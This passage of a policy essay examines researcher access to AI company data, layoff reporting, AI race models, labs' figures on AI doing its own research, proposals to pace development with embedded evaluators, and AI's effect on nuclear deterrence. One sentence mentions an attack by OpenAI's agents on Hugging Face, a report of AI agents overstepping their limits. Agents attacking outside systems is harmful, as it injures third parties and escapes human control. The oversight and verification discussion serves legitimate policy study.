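In late 2026 Johnson said that the labs had been very positive and had not turned down any of the Institute's data requests. The remark comes from Head Topics, a site that rewrites other outlets' reporting, so his exact words may have been different. His account is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on what the Institute requested, since the labs would have had little reason to refuse figures that were about to go online anyway.

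The same article points out that the usage statistics the labs publish are generally aggregated and leave out enterprise accounts. OpenAI's October figures are an example. Anthropic also covers developers' traffic but does not identify the firms behind it. A request for business records broken down by firm would therefore be a much better test of the labs' cooperation. The labs might have to refuse even if they wanted to help, because their contracts with business customers often promise confidentiality.

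The Institute is officially more cautious than its chair. According to its prospectus, it is only "exploring" access to private data and ways to link them with public records. HMRC was already looking for ways to open its data to more researchers before the Institute existed (HMRC, 2025). But tax officials can go to prison for unlawfully disclosing a taxpayer's identifiable information, so they have good reason to move slowly.

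HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £23 million for the Institute over three years. The same package gave an extra £120 million to the AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, so the government still spends far more on examining AI systems than on studying their economic effects. The government also plans to open the Institute to cooperation with other G7 countries, according to its *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

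The main weakness of the voluntary approach is that companies can withdraw. Social media researchers faced this when Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, in 2024. But in Britain, a 2017 law lets the statistics authority require all but small companies to supply information it needs for official statistics. If the labs stopped cooperating, the authority could try to use this power to demand figures on business use of AI in Britain, although a company based abroad might dispute the demand.

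### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines. A service counts as very large if at least 45 million people in the EU, about 10% of its population, use it each month. Researchers apply to the company for public data, such as posts anyone can read. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which can order the company to provide it.

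Researchers applying for internal data under the EU's Digital Services Act must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, but they don't have to be based in the EU. The Act's preamble allows for civil-society groups whose main goal is public-interest research, though in practice universities are better placed to meet the conditions. Applicants must show that they cannot get the data another way, assess the privacy risks, meet recognised security standards and file a separate application for each platform. They must also disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine*, reports some of these conditions from a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute.

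The regulator in the country where the company has its European base decides whether researchers get access. For most of the large services, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, sets out the steps. A regulator in the researcher's own country can first check the application and forward it. The Irish regulator then assesses it in full and, if satisfied, sends the company a reasoned request, which is a formal order to give access. The company may ask for changes, for instance because the data would reveal trade secrets, and the two sides may go to mediation. The regulator can later withdraw access if the researchers no longer meet the conditions.

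This is legally much stronger than anything the UK Institute has. The company cannot reject a proposal because it dislikes the question, and it has no right to approve the paper. But according to Bruns, no regulator had approved an application for internal data by September 2026, and Matheson mentions a report that the Irish regulator had rejected one. The detailed rules took effect only in October 2025, so some of the delay is probably because everyone was using the process for the first time. Even so, a researcher who applied early could have spent most of a year on paperwork without receiving any data.

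Access to public data has a longer record, which shows that a legal right can have little effect until someone enforces it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including making access unduly difficult for researchers. X had not granted direct access to any researcher in a tracker of applications cited in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers Only If They* (Samuel, 2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to screen applicants faster and give them free access. A board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*, and the Commission then clarified several points that X must take into account.

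Companies can also comply narrowly because the Act never defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this by treating data as ready-made, anonymous totals. A researcher studying how a company tests new features on its users might then receive only a table of monthly visits.

### Whether Article 40 covers AI

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act now covers one major chatbot, ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Bruns explains that the Commission had to treat ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI services. Newly listed services have four months to comply, so most of OpenAI's duties begin around the end of 2026. OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so the Irish regulator is probably responsible for Article 40 applications.

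The Digital Services Act may still not help an economist studying jobs, because researchers can demand internal data only to study what the Act calls systemic risks. These differ from the systemic risks under the EU AI Act. They include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights, but not unemployment or market concentration. A team would have a good case for data on whether ChatGPT steers voters towards one party, but to study whether it replaces junior accountants, they would have to present this as a question of fundamental rights, and a regulator could easily refuse. It is also unclear whether a company can treat conversations without a web search as outside the rules.

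Large services must also publish a yearly assessment of the risks they create and an outside audit. Companies now discuss generative AI throughout these reports, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Google's assessment, for example, now includes risks from people discussing suicide with AI and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Governments can get some information from these reports without applying for it, but the reports cover harm to users far more than changes in the economy.

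### What the EU's AI code requires

The EU AI Act applies directly to companies that build general-purpose models, so it might seem a better way to obtain evidence on structural harms. A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must always assess the four risks it singles out, including large cyber-attacks and loss of control. For each risk, the company tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm could be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

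The code treats concentration of power and damage to economic security less strictly. It lists them among the examples a company should consider when looking for other risks. The company then decides for itself whether its model poses such a risk and whether that risk meets the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk. If the company concludes that the risk does not qualify, it need not assess the risk further. A company could plausibly argue that any concentration of power comes from the AI market as a whole and not from its latest model.

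The company must describe this search for other risks in a confidential report to the Commission's AI Office, so officials can at least question its reasoning. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it can demand information to check whether they comply. But neither the Act nor the code requires companies to give economists regular data on who uses their models at work. Even a diligent company would struggle to assess market power on its own, because it does not know its rivals' sales. Competition authorities can demand sales figures from several companies, but only for their own inquiries.

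The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still binds companies that do not sign, but they have to show in some other way that they comply.

### Asking employers about layoffs

A government can also ask employers for data instead of the labs. In New York, companies with at least 50 full-time workers in the state must generally give 90 days' notice of large layoffs. In March 2025 the state added a question to the notice form, asking whether "technological innovation or automation" was a reason for the layoffs. An employer that answers yes must name the technology, such as AI or robots.

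Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that about 160 companies had filed notices since the change and that none had ticked the box. One was Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told staff in June 2025 that he expected AI to shrink the company's office workforce. When Amazon cut 14,000 office jobs that autumn, he attributed the cuts to the company's culture and said AI was not driving them, at least not yet. His explanation may well be true, but officials cannot verify it from a form with a single box.

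Employers have several reasons to leave the box empty. Admitting to automation can provoke unions, politicians and the remaining staff, and a dismissed worker's lawyer could quote the admission. Ticking the box brings the company no benefit, and the state cannot easily prove an answer wrong. Many managers may also not know whether automation caused the layoffs. If a bank merges two departments, buys AI software and loses a large client in the same year, no single reason explains the layoffs.

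The form would miss much of the effect even if every employer answered candidly. The Stanford study found that young people's employment fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them, and a firm does not have to file a layoff notice when it stops recruiting trainees. The form also does not cover small firms or small layoffs.

Employers can be much readier to mention AI to investors than to a labour department. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts, found that American employers attributed about 55,000 cuts to AI in 2025, less than 5% of the total. Some of these employers may have presented ordinary cost-cutting as innovation. Neither New York's count of zero nor Challenger's figure is therefore a reliable measure of how many jobs AI has eliminated.

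In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a national version, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled, because of AI. The Department of Labor would publish the totals. The bill went to a Senate committee and had not become law by early 2026.

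Counting unfilled vacancies would close the biggest gap in New York's form. But the bill still relies on employers to decide what AI caused, and a company that wanted to report zero could usually find another explanation. It would be better to ask for facts that an auditor can check, such as how many people a company employs and hires in each occupation and which AI services it pays for. Researchers could then estimate the effect of AI by comparing companies.

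### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

People tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, and linking records makes it easier to identify them. This is a strong argument against giving researchers the conversations, but studies of employment rarely need them. In the example of the 600 firms, the economist needed only the month each firm adopted AI and some measure of how much the firm used it. A lab could provide both without revealing anything an employee had typed.

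Keeping the public's trust could be harder than keeping the data. IBTimes UK's *UK HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax Chat* (November 2026) reported that proposed changes to HMRC's powers could let it obtain AI-generated tax calculations, although the draft did not explicitly authorise access to whole conversations. These powers are for collecting tax and have nothing to do with the Institute. But people who hear that the tax authority wants chatbot records and that the government plans to link AI data with tax files could easily conclude that the two are one scheme. A legal ban on using the research data to investigate individuals would help, provided ministers explained it before the linking began.

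Companies also have some reason to worry about their trade secrets. A list of a lab's business customers and their usage would be very valuable to a competitor, and the customers may not want rivals to know which work they are automating. Secure research systems reduce this risk, as does waiting a year before publishing detailed figures. Companies weaken their case when they call data too sensitive for researchers but sell it to customers, as Bruns notes of online platforms. Article 40 sensibly lets companies object to sharing particular data but leaves the decision to the regulator.

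Reporting is hardest on small employers. A lab already counts its customers' usage in order to bill them, so producing a monthly table would take little extra work. A restaurant with 12 staff would have new paperwork and probably little to report. In 2025 the British government dropped a plan to make employers report their staff's working hours in more detail through the payroll system, after businesses complained about the burden. Those figures would have helped researchers notice when firms cut hours instead of jobs. Exempting small firms would have addressed much of the complaint, and the rule would still have covered most employees.

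## The race between developers

If one AI lab delays a model for more testing, a rival may release first and win the customers, so each lab is tempted to accept more risk than it would alone. These race dynamics are a structural cause of risk. A government can order a company to hand over data, but it cannot easily remove this pressure to hurry. Labs study race dynamics while taking part in the race, and they hold most of the evidence about how fast it is moving.

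### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

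Two other quantities affect what the teams choose. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. This adds about 0.008 to its expected payoff, because a win avoids disaster about 80% of the time and a loss is worth nothing. The lower safety also reduces the payoff by 0.005, because the team would have won half the time anyway, and the risk of disaster in those wins is now one percentage point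 higher. The gain is larger, so the team cuts its safety, and its rival does the same. They keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal and neither can do better by changing course alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

The probability of disaster is now 50%. Had both teams kept full safety, each would still have won half the time and there would have been no disaster. For two teams, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster:

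| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Where there is a risk, lower enmity reduces it. More rivals usually increase it: with five teams, the 50% in the first row becomes 80%. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. When both teams know they are almost level, the leader can take few precautions without risking its lead. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can choose a safety level of only 0.2 before its rival finds it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake.

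Learning about a rival can also reduce the risk, which falls from 56% to 42% in the second row. A leader that knows it is far enough ahead can be completely safe and still win the race.

### Later models and an experiment

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to its rival, waits unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is only slightly behind is willing to risk deploying now, so the shared risk falls if it catches up.

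They also found that safety research can backfire. For example, a state might choose a slow version of a technology with a 5% risk of disaster over a fast version with a 40% risk. If researchers halve the risk of the fast version, the state may decide that 20% is acceptable and switch. The risk of disaster would then rise from 5% to 20%, even though the research made the fast version safer.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence that people behave as these models predict. Participants in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Their general willingness to take risks did not explain their choices by itself. But the stakes in a game are much lower than when a company's survival is at risk, and boards and managers make a company's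 decisions, not a single player.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance when a disaster would hurt both. If the danger is low, the firms can race indefinitely, and if it is high enough, they do not race. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

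This seems to contradict Armstrong and his colleagues, but the effect depends on what a lab learns about its rival. A lab may cut its testing if it learns that its rival is two months behind, but it has less reason to if it learns that the rival has stopped training as promised. A government would therefore want to make promises easier to check without publishing a ranking of unreleased models.

### How real labs differ

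The percentages in the table are not forecasts, because they depend on there being one race with one winner. Real labs release new AI models every few months, and several earn money at once. A lab that loses one round can compete in the next, so it has less reason to risk everything on winning one. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, but customers avoid an AI model that deletes their files, so some safety work helps a lab to sell.

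Other differences make real labs more dangerous than the model suggests. In the model, a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, but a real company might cause serious harm to other people and pay for only part of it, which would give it less reason to be careful.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. He admits that companies also face commercial pressure to cut corners, and that a leading lab speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race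 towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that its own practices are still far from adequate.

The assumption of a single winner would become more realistic if AI began to do most of the work of building its successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. A lab two months ahead could use its better model to extend its lead, and its rivals would be under more pressure to catch up before it was too late. It is therefore important for policymakers to know how much AI research is already automated.

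### What the labs report

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company examined internal records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

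Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders would need to see a sample of the records to check them. The company says other labs could reproduce its index and have third parties validate it (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

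The index measures who does the work, not how fast the research goes. If Claude instantly did 26 days of work on a 100-day project, the project would take 74 days and the lab could finish about 35% more projects a year. Claude's help with the other tasks would increase this gain, but time spent supervising Claude or waiting for chips would reduce it. Claude can therefore lead a quarter of the work even though Anthropic, by its own assessment, has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

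Anthropic also published figures that roughly show how it divides its effort between speed and safety. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. For research carried out by AI, the share was about 12%. One week at one company cannot show a trend, and more computing does not always make a model safer. But if every lab published its share each month, governments could see whether it fell, as the race models predict, when a rival released a better model.

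OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. The company relied on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. Governments cannot compare OpenAI's claim with Anthropic's index, because OpenAI measured the tasks its system could do, while Anthropic measured the share of its work that Claude led.

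### What outsiders find

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Mythos Preview's result was at least 16 hours, near the limit of METR's tests. Anthropic also points out that such tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so readers have to trust the labs' own accounts or find someone who can check them.

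METR (2026) checked one such account when it reviewed the risk report Anthropic had published in February. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of the model, but METR thought the sample size, the questions and their framing made the answers weak evidence about the overall risk. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

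METR had reason to distrust such surveys. In a 2025 experiment, it found that experienced programmers using AI thought they had worked about 20% faster when they had actually worked 19% slower. Those tools are now out of date, and today's probably do save time, but people may still misjudge how much.

Kirgis and colleagues tested a different part of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that an index of completed work could rise quickly while AI remained poor at deciding what to investigate or judging whether a result was convincing.

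*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) contains the most ambitious outside estimate. Its lead author, Tom Cunningham, is the economist who left OpenAI for METR. The team studied the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating even if a lab hired nobody and bought no more chips. In their model, better AI helps to find better algorithms, which produce better AI from the same computing power. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%.

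Suppose that algorithms that are 1% more efficient make AI 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI speeds up the discovery of further improvements by 0.8%. Multiplying the two gives 0.4 for this feedback loop. Existing algorithms also affect how easily researchers find new ones. If that adds 0.3, the total is 0.7. Acceleration needs a total above 1, so growth would slow unless the lab added people or chips. If AI became twice as useful for research, the loop would contribute 0.8 and the total would be 1.1, enough for progress to accelerate by itself.

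Cunningham and his co-authors used real data to estimate that AI progress would accelerate by itself only if each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised it by around 9%. They concluded that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself, though the gain per point appears to be rising.

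The gap between 9% and 15% is not a reliable safety margin. The 9% is a rough calculation based on engineers' reported gains from AI, so it may share the weaknesses METR found in surveys. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Access to chips could also hold research back, because producing ideas faster is of limited use if researchers have to queue to test them. The economists cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

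Governments also cannot simply wait for progress to speed up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that improvements can begin to amplify one another before any acceleration is visible, and that rapid progress can also have other causes. Tracking the links in the loop directly would be better, but *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Cunningham's team asks labs to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The team found no public data on the computing power used to run AI systems that do research.

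### From pausing to pacing

In 2023 Anthropic promised to halt work that might be dangerous. In February 2026 it loosened this commitment, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). The company explained that policymakers had begun to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. The new rule closely resembles the leader's choice in the 2013 race model, where the size of a team's lead limits how much safety it can choose. The decision shows a lab openly making its caution depend on its rivals, though one company's decision does not prove the model right.

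In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of the Anthropic Institute called for labs to have a way to slow or pause development together. They saw verification as the main difficulty, because "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments should set the rules, and that no single lab or company should decide the pace of innovation, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέτει θέμα παγκόσμιας επιβράδυνσης στην ανάπτυξη frontier AI* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since a government would also need a way to check that the labs had slowed down.

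More than 1,300 employees of American frontier labs have signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fist and Khan examine the letter in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They point out that it is based on the assumptions that labs are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the ability to slow it down would help. They take these claims seriously despite substantial uncertainty, and recommend preparations that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. Their approach is reasonable given an estimate like Cunningham's, which does not show that acceleration has begun but cannot rule it out in the near future.

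Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan, which begins with external evaluators in every frontier lab. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is an obstacle, since rivals who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel.

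He said he changed his position because of evidence that AI was helping to build its successors and because of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Research was therefore only part of what moved him. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary links the wider public anxiety that month largely to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee.

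### Those who would not slow down

Ghaffary reports that President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who thinks the danger is small and the prize enormous has no reason to slow down. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei does want to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, which makes it harder to persuade Beijing that the plan is mainly about safety.

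Industry leaders were divided. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that companies would set a safe pace themselves, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta preferred to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model may prevent misuse, but it does not slow the feedback loop, because the lab can still use the model for its own research. It also leaves outsiders with less to study.

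### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's plan would give evaluators continuing access similar to employees'. They would check whether a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

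This arrangement could provide much of the evidence that outside researchers lack. An evaluator could read a sample of the records behind Anthropic's index and check whether Claude led the work, or confirm that a training run had stopped. The evaluator could report this without revealing how capable the next model was. The lab would then be easier to trust, and competitors would have no new reason to rush.

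Evaluators have so far received less access than promised, according to thezvi, because labs want to protect their intellectual property and find full access expensive and inconvenient. Labs do have legitimate secrets, but if they can decide what evaluators may examine, the evaluators may miss what matters most. The contracts would also need to settle what an evaluator may publish if the company objects, as with OpenAI's outside economists.

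Others doubt that the evaluators would be independent. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that they would come from an AI safety movement with financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so Anthropic would control its competitors. This overstates the case, since by the piece's own summary Amodei wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to test the models. But the field is small, and people move between labs and the groups that assess them, as Cunningham did. Governments could reduce the problem by choosing and paying the evaluators and by barring them from working for the labs for some time afterwards.

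### The November proposals

On 30 November Amodei outlined a possible law. It would require companies to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before going further. It would also require embedded evaluators and independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models. A powerful new model could help build its successor only after a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

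The waiting period directly slows the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. A lab that needs 60 days to build each new model with the help of the previous one could complete about six generations a year. If the lab had to wait 90 days before using each new model for this work, a cycle would take 150 days and the lab would complete between two and three generations a year. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account of the essay, reports that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work. A wait of that length would still allow the lab in this example almost five generations a year.

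Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. If Google keeps up that pace, Anthropic's caution may put it at a real disadvantage without slowing the field much.

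Critics suspect that Anthropic expects to benefit. It had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air, and Alberto notes that some readers had taken the September essay for marketing even before the sale. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes an unresolved tension between warning about the race and raising money to compete in it. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules which only companies with many lawyers can afford would protect the leading firms. A 90-day waiting period for every lab could have a similar effect by keeping the current leader ahead.

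A company can benefit from a rule that also makes the public safer, so its motives do not settle whether the rule is a good one. Governments can learn more by looking at who bears the burden. Anthropic loses time in the race if its delay is genuine, and an embedded evaluator could check whether the delay was caused by safety work or by something more ordinary, such as late chip deliveries. Legislators could meet Le Pogam's objection by applying the waiting period only to models above a high capability threshold, so that small companies would not need to comply.

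Other critics consider the plan much too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. A ban in one country would leave the others racing, but so would the speed limit he proposes, unless the United States and China found a way to verify each other's training runs.

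## AI and nuclear stability

Nuclear-armed states avoid attacking one another largely because the victim could fire back. Some researchers fear that AI will weaken this restraint by helping a state find the weapons its rival would retaliate with. This structural risk is unusually hard to study because AI labs have no data on submarine movements and governments classify most of what they know.

### Why a defensive state might strike first

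A state's second-strike forces are the nuclear weapons it expects to survive an attack and use in retaliation. States hide them in submarines, move them around on trucks or bury them in hardened silos. As long as enough would survive, neither side gains by attacking. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines strategic stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them.

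AI could create both incentives. Software that quickly combines data from satellites, drones and underwater sensors might find a missile truck or a submarine and track it until a weapon arrived. An attacker might also prevent retaliation without finding every missile. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could knock out the command centres that would order a retaliatory strike.

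Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles and wants only to deter its neighbour. If the neighbour could destroy half of them, 50 would survive. If better tracking let it destroy 90%, only ten would survive, and missile defences might stop some of those. The country still wouldn't want a war, but its leaders would know that they could lose most of their arsenal if they waited.

Suppose a state's leaders rate peace at 0 and a war their neighbour starts at −100. When their missiles are safe, starting the war themselves is just as bad, so they have no reason to do it. If striking first would limit the damage to −80, they would prefer it once they thought an attack more than 80% likely. If it would limit the damage to −60, the threshold would fall to 60%. The neighbour can make the same calculation and may attack sooner because it fears being attacked, so two states that both want peace can end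 up at war.

Real leaders don't decide by such calculations, and most would probably try something less drastic first. A state can build more missiles or adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. Launching on warning saves the missiles but leaves only minutes to find out whether the warning is real. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistan with BrahMos cruise missiles, which had AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues recount that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

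A state might also want to track its rival's weapons without planning to attack. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, suggested in 2018 that this ability could give the state leverage in negotiations, according to a press release reproduced by ScienceBlog. But the rival cannot be sure of the state's intentions. It has to assume that the state is planning a disarming strike, as *AI and ISR*, a post on an online forum, points out.

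### Whether AI could find the weapons

A disarming strike would be extremely difficult. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, the attacker would have to prevent a launch on warning and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers, all at once. If a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%, assuming the attempts are independent. Even at 99% per submarine, there is almost a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can destroy many cities.

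Truck-mounted missile launchers are easier to see but can move and hide. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) examines the claim that satellites passing every 24 minutes, helped by drones, could follow them in real time. This assumes the tracking would work against crews who use concealment and deception. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 16 kilometres between satellite passes, so drones would have to track it during that time, probably over defended territory.

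The defender can also respond with decoys, jamming or new patrol routes, and can use AI to plan them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) questions whether defenders could always keep up. Construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines formally began in 2020 and is scheduled to finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI speeds up science, a rival could discover a weakness long before a navy could replace its fleet. This argument is strong for submarines but weaker for trucks, because an army can buy decoys fairly quickly.

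These difficulties should deter an attacker, but they may not reassure the defender, who cannot be sure how good the attacker's tracking is. RAND's 2018 report, quoted by Government Executive (2018), concluded that even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles might substantially undermine a state's sense of security. States with fewer weapons have more reason to worry. The US defence department estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads, while the United States had 1,770 deployed, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024).

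Experts in China and the United States have nevertheless argued that their own side is vulnerable. Su and colleagues cite a 2018 report from Tsinghua University, which described Chinese and Russian fears that their mobile launchers could be tracked. They also cite a 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which warned that AI and better sensors could expose American submarines and recommended supplementing them with truck-mounted missiles. Livermore designs nuclear weapons, so it has an institutional interest in new ones, but its technical concern may be right.

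### AI in nuclear command

States could create a different danger by putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that detect an attack, help leaders choose a response and carry their orders. People might decide too quickly or trust a machine too much. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* distinguishes decisions about using nuclear weapons from the systems that support those decisions. For example, a president could make the decision personally after AI had selected the data, estimated the threat and ranked the options.

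AI could also make these systems safer. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the optimists' case that AI could make early warning more accurate when weapons such as hypersonic missiles leave less time to respond. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, which a better system might never have raised.

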